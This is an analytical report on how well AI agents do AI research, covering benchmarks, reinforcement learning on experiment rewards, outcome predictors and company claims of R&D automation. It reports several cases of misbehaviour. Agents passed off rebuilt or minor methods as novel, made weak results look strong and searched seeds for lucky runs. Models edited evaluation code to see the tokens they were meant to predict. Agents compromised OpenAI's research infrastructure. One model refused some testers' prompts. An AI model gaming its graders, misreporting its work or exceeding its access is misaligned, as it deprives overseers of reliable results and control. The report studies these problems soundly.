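GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning the method's source. Fable 5.1 also started to build SDPO, but gave up after several bad results and presented another change, which contributed little, as its main novelty. In a separate experiment, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the original paper. None of these attempts matched SDPO's score.

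So the agents still had problems after they had the right idea. Fable 5.1 had a method that works but dropped it after a few failures. This looks much like the personality run, where the agent gave up its most ambitious aim after an early test found nothing. In both cases the agent seems to have concluded from failed experiments that the idea was wrong, when its implementation or settings may have been at fault. A researcher who knows that a method has worked for someone else should be more patient with it, but Fable 5.1 apparently was not.

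People also often have trouble getting a published method to work, and the test covered only one method. Epoch AI chose SDPO knowing that it had succeeded. Most human researchers who set out to invent a post-training technique with 3,000 GPU-hours would probably fail to match it. The result therefore shows that the agents could not match a good human discovery, but it does not show how they compare with the average human attempt. Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better on the task than models from a year earlier would have. They plan to repeat the test with other methods.

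### Other tests with hidden methods or measures

Several benchmarks have tested agents on a larger number of similar questions. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, February 2026) draws on five recent papers. The agent receives each paper's data, baselines and test code, but not its proposed method, and has to find a method of its own. The agent improved on the baselines in only one of 15 attempts. One success shows that an agent can sometimes do this, but a researcher who delegated such a project would usually get nothing useful back.

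*MLS-Bench* is broader, with 140 tasks in 12 areas. Each asks the agent to improve one part of an AI system and show that the improvement carries over to other settings and scales. The agents were far from reliably beating methods designed by people, and they found tuning easier than inventing new methods. Agents in the nanoGPT speedrun showed the same pattern, so the small, safe steps they took there were probably not due only to the contest's rules.

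FrontierML, which Synthetic Sciences released in November 2026, tests newer models and doesn't show them how they will be scored. According to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026), a news report, it consists of 25 open problems, such as how to train a language model without backpropagation, the standard way of calculating gradients. Agents have 12 hours, powerful chips, and collections of papers and datasets. They have to devise their own measures of progress and decide how far to trust them, because the benchmark applies its hidden evaluation only at the end.

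FrontierML therefore tests research judgement more directly than a speedrun does. An agent that invents a convenient but misleading measure, like the word lists in the personality paper, can steadily improve its score on that measure and still do badly in the final evaluation. Claude Fable 5.2 did best, with a normalised average of 0.523, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. None of the five models tested reached the benchmark's threshold for high performance on any of the 25 problems. The weakness therefore persists in models newer than those in the shadow evaluations, although a 12-hour limit leaves little time to recover from a bad start.

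### Faults in the models and faults in the tests

Some of the failures are weak evidence about the agents' research ability. A simple program could already count pages, warn an agent when it is spending too fast, or refuse to accept a paper before the agent has used its review credit. Kirgis and colleagues put such rules in written instructions, which an agent can lose track of over several days as it condenses its earlier work to save memory. Models may also get better at keeping track of instructions without such programs.

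The test's design may partly explain the negative papers. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had failed to answer the question. A researcher whose six ideas had all failed might have told a supervisor so, and an agent with that option might have done the same, although the question would still have gone unanswered.

Fable 5's failure in InnovationEval may also be due to restrictions on the model. In June 2026, DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that several outside testers could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8. If this happened in Epoch AI's test, the result understates what the model can do. But Fable 5 was the best model in Prime Intellect's speedrun, so the restrictions did not block all AI research.

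Poor planning of time and experiments looks more like a weakness of the models, because it appears in tests with very different designs. *InnovatorBench* (Wu et al., 2026) reports impatience and poor resource management in models as old as Claude 4 and GPT-5. But the task also seems to matter. Fable 5 worked productively on the speedrun for more than a week, perhaps because the score kept showing that there was more to gain. In an open project, an agent has to rely on its own judgement or a critic's to know that its work is unfinished, and Opus 4.8 did not respond well to its critics.

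The agents' clearest weakness is drawing conclusions from thin evidence. Opus 4.8 and Sol did this with the TabPFN question, many of Codex's papers relied on experiments that were too small, and Fable 5.1 gave up on a method that was known to work. These cases involve four models, at least three scaffolds, and both human and automatic grading, so a fault in any one test can't explain them all. The agents' own reviewers had pointed out many of the flaws, so a lack of information wasn't the main problem.

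It is less clear whether the models could have acted on that criticism if the software had made them start again. They could create subagents with no memory of the failed approach, but they rarely used them to start over. To test whether the models were merely stuck, researchers could force a restart after, say, three rejections and see whether the next attempt was better or just failed in a new way. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their study with more papers, better scaffolds and newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5. Giving a few human researchers the same questions, budget and six days would make the results much easier to interpret.

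## Whether a model can be trained in research judgement

The agents in the shadow evaluations and in InnovationEval could write the code for an experiment, but they often chose the wrong experiments and overinterpreted the results. Developers usually respond to a weakness like this by training the next model on the missing skill. Reinforcement learning has worked well for programming and mathematics, where a computer can score each attempt. The obvious way to teach research judgement is to apply reinforcement learning to the whole sequence from idea to code to experiment to result.

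The model proposes an idea, and software or another model turns it into code and runs it. The reward is how far the result beats the baseline, for example

reward = baseline's validation loss − new recipe's validation loss

Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the reasoning that led to well-rewarded ideas. Nobody has to define good judgement, because the model learns whatever habits lead to better results.

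### The cost of a reward

If each experiment uses 24 GPU-hours at $2.50 an hour, one reward costs $60 and 100,000 rewards cost $6 million. Scoring a coding task by running a few tests costs a fraction of a cent.

These figures are illustrative, but real ones are not far off. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, used the same hourly price. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected results from 2,653 experiments on small and medium-sized models, which took 171,862 GPU-hours, or about 65 each. At $2.50 an hour, the costs compare as follows:

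| Source of the reward | GPU-hours | One reward | 100,000 rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding task (illustrative) | – | $0.001 | $100 |
| Small experiment (illustrative) | 24 | $60 | $6 million |
| Average experiment in Wang and colleagues | 65 | $160 | $16 million |
| Their experiments on reinforcement learning for code | 407 | $1,020 | $102 million |
| Training a model with 3 billion weights, as Zhao and colleagues did | 1,150 | $2,900 | $290 million |

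A leading AI company could easily afford $6 million, so cost doesn't rule out the method for small experiments. Time may be a bigger obstacle. Reinforcement learning proceeds in rounds, and if each round waits a day for its experiments, 70 rounds take more than two months. Random variation between seeds means the model needs more rewards, although errors in single rewards tend to average out.

### A trial of the obvious method

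Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, tried this on two problems. One was to find a better way to post-train a small model in mathematics, and the other was to lower nanoGPT's loss within 25 minutes of training on eight chips. An open model with 30 billion weights proposed the ideas. Each nanoGPT round tested 128 of them on up to 1,024 chips at once. At $2.50 per chip-hour, a round would cost about $1,070, and 68 rounds about $73,000.

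The ideas improved on average, but the best idea in each round did not. Mean accuracy on the mathematics problem rose from 25% to 34%, with failed programs counted as zero, although the unchanged baseline scored 48%. By the end, 119 of the 128 nanoGPT ideas were versions of the same two simple changes, up from 51 at the start. The model also spent less time thinking, apparently because long thinking led to complicated ideas whose code failed more often.

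The reward was probably part of the problem. For nanoGPT it was 1 divided by the loss, and a crashed program earned zero. The baseline's loss of 3.255 earned 0.307, while the best loss in the study, 3.141, earned 0.318. An idea that matched that record but had a 10% chance of crashing would earn only 0.287 on average, less than a change that did nothing. The break-even crash risk for such an idea was about 3.5%. Rewarding the gain over the baseline instead would remove this penalty on risky ideas. Si, Yang and colleagues tried other remedies, including a penalty for similar ideas, but stopped when they saw no clear benefit in the first few rounds.

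They had more success with search, in which they showed Claude Opus 4.5 the results of earlier ideas and asked it for new ones, without changing its weights. Within ten rounds, the time needed to reach the nanoGPT target fell from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, though people had already reached 2.1 minutes. Claude was a much stronger model than the one they trained, so this doesn't show that search is better in general.

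### Lessons from small experiments

None of these ideas had to work at a larger scale. A reward from a 25-minute run favours changes that help early, even if they would fall behind in a longer run. A model trained on thousands of such rewards may come to favour quick gains in general. The best recipe for the mathematics problem left out a standard safeguard that limits how far the model can change in one step. Leaving it out may be harmless in a short run on a small model but cause trouble in a long run on a large one.

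Repeating the small experiment wouldn't correct this bias. A model trained on the smaller runs in Zhao and colleagues' re-test would have ranked the changes wrongly for the larger runs.

A habit can also fail between models of similar size. In Wang and colleagues' records, most variants of the optimiser Muon helped in four settings, so a simple statistical method predicted that another variant would improve the result by 0.018 in a fifth. That variant made the result worse by 0.036. The recipe in the fifth setting already used Muon. Claude Opus 5, which could read the description of the recipe, predicted that the result would get worse by 0.035 without seeing any records.

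### Predicting results without the experiment

A model that could predict results would make many experiments unnecessary. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can do this, using pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two methods for getting a chatbot to break its rules. Both ideas in a pair came from the same paper, which made a fair comparison more likely, and the paper had to compare them on at least three benchmarks. The winner was the idea that did better on most of them. Annotators checked the 1,585 test pairs against the papers.

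The team trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. This system picked the winner in 77% of the test pairs. Without the training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, and other leading models of the time did little better. These lower scores still seem better than guessing, although the team described them as no better. A model had to choose the same idea again when the order was reversed, so tossing a coin each time would have scored 25%.

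Twenty-five experts also judged 45 of the harder pairs, with five experts to each pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%), so the claim that the system beats experts is based on a difference of only seven pairs. Each expert spent only about nine minutes on a pair. Counting only the best expert on each topic, chosen after the results were in, raised the human score to 60%. Still, the experts had published on these topics or read widely about them, and their majority vote was no better than chance. This fits the disappointing record of published transformer changes.

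The results might have been in GPT-4.1's training data, so the team made sure that at least one idea in each test pair appeared after that data ended. The search tool could find only papers from before that date. A model could also score well by picking whichever idea seemed newer, because a paper's new method usually beats its baselines, but the system was about as accurate when the older idea had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't make the system favour them. The strictest check used 33 comparisons from unpublished projects. The system got 21 right, or 63.6%, and random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time.

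These checks can't correct errors in the papers themselves, such as badly tuned baselines. A model trained on such papers learns to predict what researchers will report, which isn't always what works.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, got a similar result with a much smaller model. They built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, leaving out close results, and trained a model with 8 billion weights to pick the winner. It was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. A version that also explained its choices scored 71.35%.

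The newest models predict experiment results fairly well without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models propose 288 changes to programs for eight small tasks, then asked five models to predict each new score. Claude Opus 5.5 got the direction right for 82% of the changes, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results (R² = 0.49). If the errors follow a normal distribution, picking the idea with the highest prediction yields √R² of the best idea's gain, or about 70%. The direction was easier to guess than in real research, because the team had asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse.

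Models judge research ideas much better when they have records of past experiments. Wang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 to rank changes it had not seen tested. The correlation between its ranking and the true one averaged 0.51 without records and 0.77 with records from the same setting. Records from other settings raised the correlation from 0.63 to 0.73 on a different group of tasks. In one setting, the weakest of 13 models did better with records than the strongest did without them. Part of what people call research taste may therefore be memory of past results. AI companies keep private logs of their experiments, including the failures that papers leave out, so they are probably best placed to teach models this judgement.

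Prediction has so far improved research agents only modestly. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues at Meta (2026) had an agent write 15 candidate programs at each step and an untrained model choose which one to run. The average score on 20 tasks rose from 0.684 to 0.711, or to 0.729 if the model could run small pilot experiments before choosing. Testing every candidate and keeping the best would have given 0.748, so better choices could add only about 0.064. The version with pilots achieved 70% of that gain.

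### Ideas before and after the work

Expert opinion of a proposal would be an even cheaper reward than a prediction, but it seems to be a poor one. In an earlier study, Chenglei Si and colleagues had experts rate research ideas without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them. The experts found the AI system's ideas more novel. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had 43 researchers carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones, which took about 100 hours each. Other experts rated the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from. These are the average ratings out of 10:

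| Measure | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas' scores fell much further on every measure. The human ideas finished ahead, but with only 43 projects the difference could be due to chance. The AI system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so newer models may have better ideas. The more lasting lesson is that experts' ratings of a proposal did little to predict how the project would turn out. Among the AI ideas, proposals rated more exciting even tended to lead to less exciting projects.

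A model trained on such ratings would learn to write exciting proposals. Paying people to test each idea properly avoids this but costs far more than $60. At the study's rates of $20 an hour and a $600 bonus, the labour alone cost roughly $2,700 per idea.

### A model trained to run experiments

Training has clearly improved the narrower skill of running a series of experiments to raise a score on a fixed measure. In *MLExpert*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-weight model on old contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. They tested it on MLE-Bench Lite, a set of 22 other Kaggle contests, with up to 12 hours for each. Its scores would have won a medal 72.7% of the time, up from 37.9% before this training.

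Training on examples of general coding and tool use raised the medal rate to 47.0%, and adding examples of other models working on machine learning and scientific problems raised it to 62.1%. Reinforcement learning added about ten more points, but only in a modified form. Two standard methods, which reward a whole attempt once it is over, lowered the rate to 56.1% and 60.6%. Du and colleagues instead rewarded the decisions leading up to each experiment as soon as its result came in. The reward ranged from −1 for a crash to about 2 for a gold-medal score, with a small bonus for beating the previous result. The comparison is good evidence that shorter feedback loops help.

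The skill carried over to some extent. On 12 MLS-Bench tasks that involved improving part of an algorithm, the trained model did better than the original on ten and worse on one. But every task had a fixed scoring method, so the training may have taught it little about choosing a question.

A good scaffold can also produce high medal rates without any training. In *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), an agent kept a list of what might be limiting its performance and tested one explanation at a time. It won medals in 70.7% of contests in the full MLE-Bench within 24 hours, and 76.0% within 48. These results suggest that some of what looks like judgement is orderly working habits that developers can write into the software. They don't show whether training or scaffolding is better, because the models and the sets of contests differ.

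### Can anyone train the rest?

In *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*, the AI researcher Daniel Paleka argues that nobody really knows how to train research taste. He expects companies to try reinforcement learning on the whole sequence from idea to result, but notes that outcomes are sparse and arrive long after the idea. For now, he sees more promise in training models to find bugs, monitor experiments and spot odd results. Those tasks have quick feedback, and doing them well would also let human researchers learn faster.

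Others are more hopeful. Wang and colleagues want to train dedicated predictors on large collections of experimental records, and Wen, Si and colleagues suggest using their system to reward a model that generates ideas. People learn research judgement without seeing the outcomes of hundreds of their own papers. A doctoral student picks up habits such as checking a surprising result and looking for other explanations, often by working on problems whose answers the supervisor already knows. Models might learn the same habits on problems with quick feedback, then apply them to questions whose answers nobody can score.

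At least one kind of judgement has improved quickly. Jaffe and Sherburn separated it from coding by having each model or human expert only describe experiments, while a fixed AI coder carried them out. They then calculated

compute multiplier = GPU-hours the expert needed ÷ GPU-hours the model needed

for the same score. GPT-4 had a multiplier of 0.03. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, against the best of at least two experts on each task. Developers may not have trained directly for this skill, in which case it came with general progress and deliberate training could add more.

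But these tasks also had fixed scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a truly new component, but neither did any of the experts' submissions, so the tasks may not have required one.

It is hard even to say which research direction is the right one to choose. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) gave eight models 80 choices between the next step that a paper's authors had recommended and a plausible alternative from a similar paper. Each pair was shown in both orders, and the models chose the authors' step both times in 45% to 67.5% of cases, compared with 25% for random answers. But the authors could be wrong, so a model that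 disagrees with them doesn't necessarily have bad judgement. Citation counts are no better as a reward, since they take years to build up and partly reflect how well known a laboratory is.

Paleka's claim therefore seems too pessimistic about designing experiments towards a known goal, but about right for choosing the goal.

### Learning to please the grader

A model trained on any substitute for research success can exploit the substitute's errors. A predictor that judges 77% of pairs of ideas correctly is useful for sorting ideas written without it in mind. But a model trained to score well on the predictor is also rewarded for bad ideas that the predictor overrates, so it can learn to produce more of them.

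Some of this happens even without training. If the predictor's errors are random and vary as much as the true quality of the ideas, then on average only half of the top-scoring idea's apparent lead over the rest is real. Training can make this worse, because the model may find systematic errors in the predictor's scores and repeatedly exploit them.

Mule and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained their predictor by reinforcement learning alone. It learned to earn the reward with incomplete reasoning, so they had to train it on worked examples first. Real experiments are harder to game, but models can still do it. While Si, Yang and colleagues were developing their nanoGPT test, models several times changed the program in ways that gave it access to the tokens it was supposed to predict. The team then fixed the evaluation code to prevent this. Jaffe and Sherburn used careful task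 design and an AI auditor, and found no cheating in the official submissions of the four strongest models.

A grader that reads a write-up is probably easier to fool than one that runs the code. A model trained on that grader's verdicts could learn to make weak results look strong, as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 already did in InnovationEval. Developers could limit this by testing a random sample of the approved ideas at a larger scale and retraining the grader on the results. Testing 1% of 100,000 ideas at $2,900 each would cost $2.9 million, which is affordable. But checking a research direction this way could take years.

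## What AI companies report about AI in their own research

Outsiders can only test agents on tasks they can set up and afford. AI companies use similar agents, often newer ones, on real research every day, with far more compute and private records of past experiments. This makes them better placed than anyone else to know how much AI speeds up the work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published figures in 2026, but most of these figures measure how much the companies use AI, which is much easier to measure than research progress.

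### Eight times the code

In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, an essay about its use of Claude. According to VibeCodeHQ, Claude's share of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebase (accepted into its working software) rose from low single digits before the company launched its coding agent in February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. By September the share was over 90%, according to Infobae's report on an October securities filing.

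The share of code written by AI is easy to misread because it also depends on how much code people write. Suppose a team writes 1,000 lines a week by hand and Claude writes 4,000, or 80% of the total. The share would rise to 90% if Claude wrote 9,000 lines, doubling the total, but also if Claude's output stayed the same and people wrote only 444 lines, reducing the total. The share also doesn't indicate whether the code was worth writing or who decided what it should do.

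Anthropic also reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per quarter in the spring of 2026 as engineers had between 2021 and 2025. This does not fit well with the first figure, because if people still wrote a fifth of that code, they would be writing 1.6 times as much by hand as before they had agents, which seems unlikely. Perhaps Claude's share was well above 80%, or the two figures cover different groups of people.

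According to TokenFeed, Anthropic called lines of code an imperfect measure and said that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the real gain. In a March poll of 130 employees, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with AI, and the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had made its internal research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported.

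These estimates are compatible, because they measure different things. If AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

With *s* at one half and *k* at eight, research speeds up by a factor of about 1.8. Even if coding took no time, the factor could not exceed 2. The real share of time spent coding is unknown, and researchers may respond to faster coding by doing more of it. But the example shows how an eightfold increase in code could go with a research speedup of less than two, even if every line was useful.

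### Who led the work

Anthropic reports two figures that come closer to measuring research itself. One is the share of its research and development work that Claude rated as led by AI (level 4 on Epoch AI's scale). That share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to about 26% in August.

The rise is very fast, but Anthropic's counting method probably exaggerates it. A small improvement in many tasks just below level 4 can raise the share a lot. A model that mistakes plausible results for finished ones when it does research may also do so when it grades research. Having people rate a random sample of the same tasks would show how large the problem of grading errors is.

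The other figure concerns research judgement. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than the researcher had at difficult moments in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The article notes that daily research is largely a chain of such decisions.

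This seems more informative than any amount of code, because poor choices between experiments did so much damage in the shadow evaluations. But in each case a person had already chosen the question and brought the work to the point where Claude took over. Good next steps also don't guarantee a good project, since the agent in the TabPFN run took many sensible steps and still drew an unjustified conclusion.

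### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI judged its own work against its own definition. The claim is still fairly believable, because the definition requires only well-defined tasks of up to a few days, done under human direction, and agents had already done such work in several outside tests. OpenAI next wants a system that would set its own research questions (Fortune, 2026), which is a much more demanding goal.

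Most of OpenAI's evidence concerns how much its researchers use agents. By mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the people's total working time. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

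An agent-workday measures how long an agent runs, regardless of what it achieves, as The Rundown AI notes. Claude Fable 5's 8.7 days on the nanoGPT speedrun, which produced an excellent result, would count as 26 agent-workdays. Each six-day run in the shadow evaluations would count as up to 18, though each produced a paper that its grader rejected. Agents also run at night and in parallel, so four agents working for six hours count as three agent-workdays. The ratio measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* makes the same distinction. The average may not describe a typical researcher either, since the heaviest users spend more than ten times as much as the median.

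Spending can also jump for reasons unrelated to how much research people do. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that the median researcher's daily spending stayed around $150 into July and then rose steeply to about $600. He guessed that staff had just gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, part of the rise may come from the new model's higher price or longer reasoning.

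OpenAI also tracks how often agents succeed at tasks researchers assign them, using another AI system to classify the outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, for both long and short tasks. But OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 50 of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 20 clearly failed and 30 were uncertain, the published rate would be 71%, while the true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 80%. Uncertain outcomes are probably most common in open-ended work, which matters most for an AI researcher system, so the published rates may be least informative there.

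OpenAI's observations about requests for technical help are less prominent but more convincing. Several teams held office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts to a main technical help channel also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel to which the requests moved. Nobody had a reason to make these numbers look good, and people who are stuck usually keep asking until something works. This is good evidence that agents have taken over much of the troubleshooting, which the researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 had described as slow.

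### A record month for experiments

The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was higher in August 2026 than at any earlier point since the company began counting in January 2025. More experiments should help, because detecting a small gain takes many runs. But OpenAI notes that its compute also grew significantly over that period, so researchers would probably have run more experiments even without agents.

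August was also an unusual month in which to set a record. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. On 7 August, concerns about Astra's hacking abilities led to further restrictions. Over the following week, in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%. Researchers moved most of that compute, about 85% of the decline, to other models.

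So the count peaked while researchers were partly shut out of work on their most advanced models. Using the chips for other work was sensible, but an experiment on an older model may contribute less to the next model than an experiment on the most advanced one, and both are counted equally.

The count also rises when experiments are wasteful. Running one recipe on 27 seeds counts as 27 experiments, whether the purpose is to measure a small gain honestly or to find a lucky run, as the agents did in InnovationEval. An agent that misses a bug and has to repeat everything doubles its count. A researcher with excellent judgement might settle the question with one small test, and would look less productive by this measure.

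### Claims that shrank

General figures like these are harder to check than a claim that a model did a particular piece of research. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol, it said that Sol had independently post-trained a smaller model, Luna. A researcher had given Sol a "fairly under-specified prompt" to find the right training settings, choose suitable chips, start the training script and check that everything was running correctly. Kathy Shi, an OpenAI researcher, said that a team of senior researchers might previously have done this work, and that the automated researcher now felt "pretty close".

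A later update to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* makes the achievement sound more ordinary. Jason Liu, another OpenAI employee, said that most of the configuration already existed from Sol's own post-training, and that Sol had to adapt it to the smaller model and run the job. He estimated that without Sol, this would have "taken two staff researchers maybe an extra two weeks". He still called it a huge deal.

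Liu's estimate comes to about 20 days of skilled work, a lot to get from one short prompt. But people had already made the difficult decisions about what data to use, what to reward and how to tell whether the model was improving. Sol also moved a working recipe to a smaller model, where mistakes matter less. Sol did the engineering it was given to a high standard, but this is little evidence of whether it could have invented the recipe.

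Anthropic had a similar experience with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it introduced in April 2026. According to the system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, the company checked early claims that the model had made large contributions to research and found that the contributions were smaller than claimed.

Human researchers have this weakness too. They claimed speedups of up to 2x for their optimisers, but Wen and colleagues measured at most 1.4x. People who have just seen an impressive result tend to notice what the new method did and forget how much they had already prepared. So readers should probably discount any such story that nobody has followed up, especially one from a product launch.

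Liu's figure is also an example of time saved, which companies and their employees often cite. Time saved is more useful than a count of tokens, but its value depends on what the two researchers did with the two weeks. Research went faster if they designed a better recipe, but it may not have if they spent the time waiting for chips or checking other agents' work. Time saved can also be overstated, because agents take on jobs that nobody would have done by hand. If an agent writes ten analyses that would each take a person a day, but people would have done only one of them, it saved one day of work.

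### No acceleration at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concluded that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It said that AI was automating some parts of the work but that humans remained involved. According to Decrypt's account of the findings, about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. An internal index of the models' capabilities had risen at a steady rate.

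An index of capabilities measures the output of research, so it is better evidence of AI's effect on progress than tokens or code. If AI can write most of the code while capabilities improve no faster than before, a high share of AI-written code is not enough to speed up progress. But the steady rate does not show that AI contributed nothing. Without AI, progress might have slowed as the easier improvements ran out, or keeping the same pace might have required more people.

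The company's public statements a month later were rather different. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Gemini's development, said on the company's podcast that agents now control part of its compute and use it to run their own experiments for the next Gemini. The agents decide which experiments to run and manage the budget, according to *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026), although the company has not said what share of its compute they control. In an interview that The News International reported at the end of November, Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains.

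Both accounts could be true. The October report concerned Gemini 4 Argon and the work before it, and the agents may have started to matter later. Kavukcuoglu may also have used the term loosely to mean any help AI gives in building its successor, since he insisted that full recursive self-improvement was still far away. But the report gave a finding and a measured trend, whereas a person in an interview can call something a "major factor" without saying how large it is. The October finding is the better evidence for the period it covers, and no comparable figure exists yet for the period since.

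### Fourteen metrics

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, which appeared in March 2026, was an attempt to find better measures. In it, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics and listed the weaknesses of each. Ten of them bear on how far automation has gone:

| Metric | How it could mislead |
|---|---|
| AI scores on tests of AI research tasks | The tests lack the vague goals and long timescales of real projects |
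| Trials comparing people, AI systems and mixed teams | Results depend on the tasks and on how skilled the people are |
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | It doesn't separate better algorithms from better data or larger training runs |
| Staff estimates of how much AI helps | They are subjective, and people raise their expectations over time |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Researchers may play it down to protect their reputations |
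| How researchers spend their time | Software can't record thinking away from the screen, or mental effort |
| Number of researchers and the spread of their performance | A company may hire more people while AI makes each of them more valuable |
| How the company divides its compute among activities | Companies may sort activities differently |
| Compute as a share of research spending | It also rises with chip prices and larger training runs |
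| Actions that AI systems may take without approval | Formal permissions may not match practice |

The other four concern human oversight, meaning how well people understand and control what AI systems do in research. They include how often AI-generated work has defects that reviewers missed, and how often AI systems try to sabotage experiments or hide misbehaviour.

The companies have begun to publish some of these kinds of figures. Anthropic's poll, for example, is a staff estimate, and OpenAI reported that the share of its compute going to internal coding agents and similar uses grew a hundredfold in six months. Such a large increase was possible only because the share started at 1% or less.

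The fall in compute needed to reach a given score is probably the most useful of the ten, because it measures what research achieves. If a company needs half as much compute this year as last year to reach the same score, its efficiency has doubled. If efficiency grew faster after the company's researchers adopted agents, that would be some evidence that research had accelerated. The company would not know how much of the change came from AI, since it might also have hired better people or given them more chips.

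Chan and colleagues recommend using the metrics together because none of them is reliable alone. But even together, they can be misleading. If AI does every part of research except setting the direction, most of the metrics will show a high level of automation even though progress is still limited by the few people who set the direction. Automating that last part could speed up progress dramatically while hardly changing the metrics.

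### What happens when someone measures

Trials comparing people's work with and without AI would answer the question most directly. METR ran one in 2025, in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The programmers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them about 20%.

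The tools were those of early 2025, and the programmers were not AI researchers, so the 19% has little bearing on what happens at Anthropic now. The gap between what the programmers believed and what was measured matters more. If skilled people can be wrong about whether a tool helps at all, a median estimate from 130 employees is weak evidence that AI makes them four times as productive. Anthropic (2025) at least supplemented an earlier survey of 132 engineers and researchers with 53 long interviews and records of their Claude use. Usage records can show that people rely on AI, but not how long the work would have taken without it.

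METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but announced in February 2026 that it would have to change the design. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some held back the tasks they expected AI to help with most, which would make AI look less useful than it was. METR thought that programmers had probably become faster with AI by then, but considered its data only weak evidence of how much faster.

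There seems to be no independent measurement from 2026 of how much AI speeds up AI researchers. A company could measure this by randomly choosing which projects get agents, but that would slow down highly paid staff while the company is racing its competitors. A less disruptive option would be to vary how much each team may spend on agents and see how results change. That would measure the value of extra spending, which a company needs to know anyway, but not the total effect of having agents.

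Even a good trial might miss some limits. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, by Hall, describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that scientists use AI a lot but that it helps less in the laboratory. AI researchers also have to wait for experiments, because a training run doesn't finish sooner just because an agent wrote the code.

### Knowing more and having more to sell

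Only the companies can see their agents' logs, unreleased models and failed experiments, but they also have reasons to make automation sound close. Anthropic and OpenAI sell coding agents, so reporting that AI writes a high share of their code advertises their products. The need for investment is an even stronger incentive. The Next Web reported that Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, said recursive self-improvement was becoming a key part of the case for investing in AI and admitted that current revenues cannot sustain the spending. A company that needs investors to fund that spending benefits if people believe its models will soon improve themselves.

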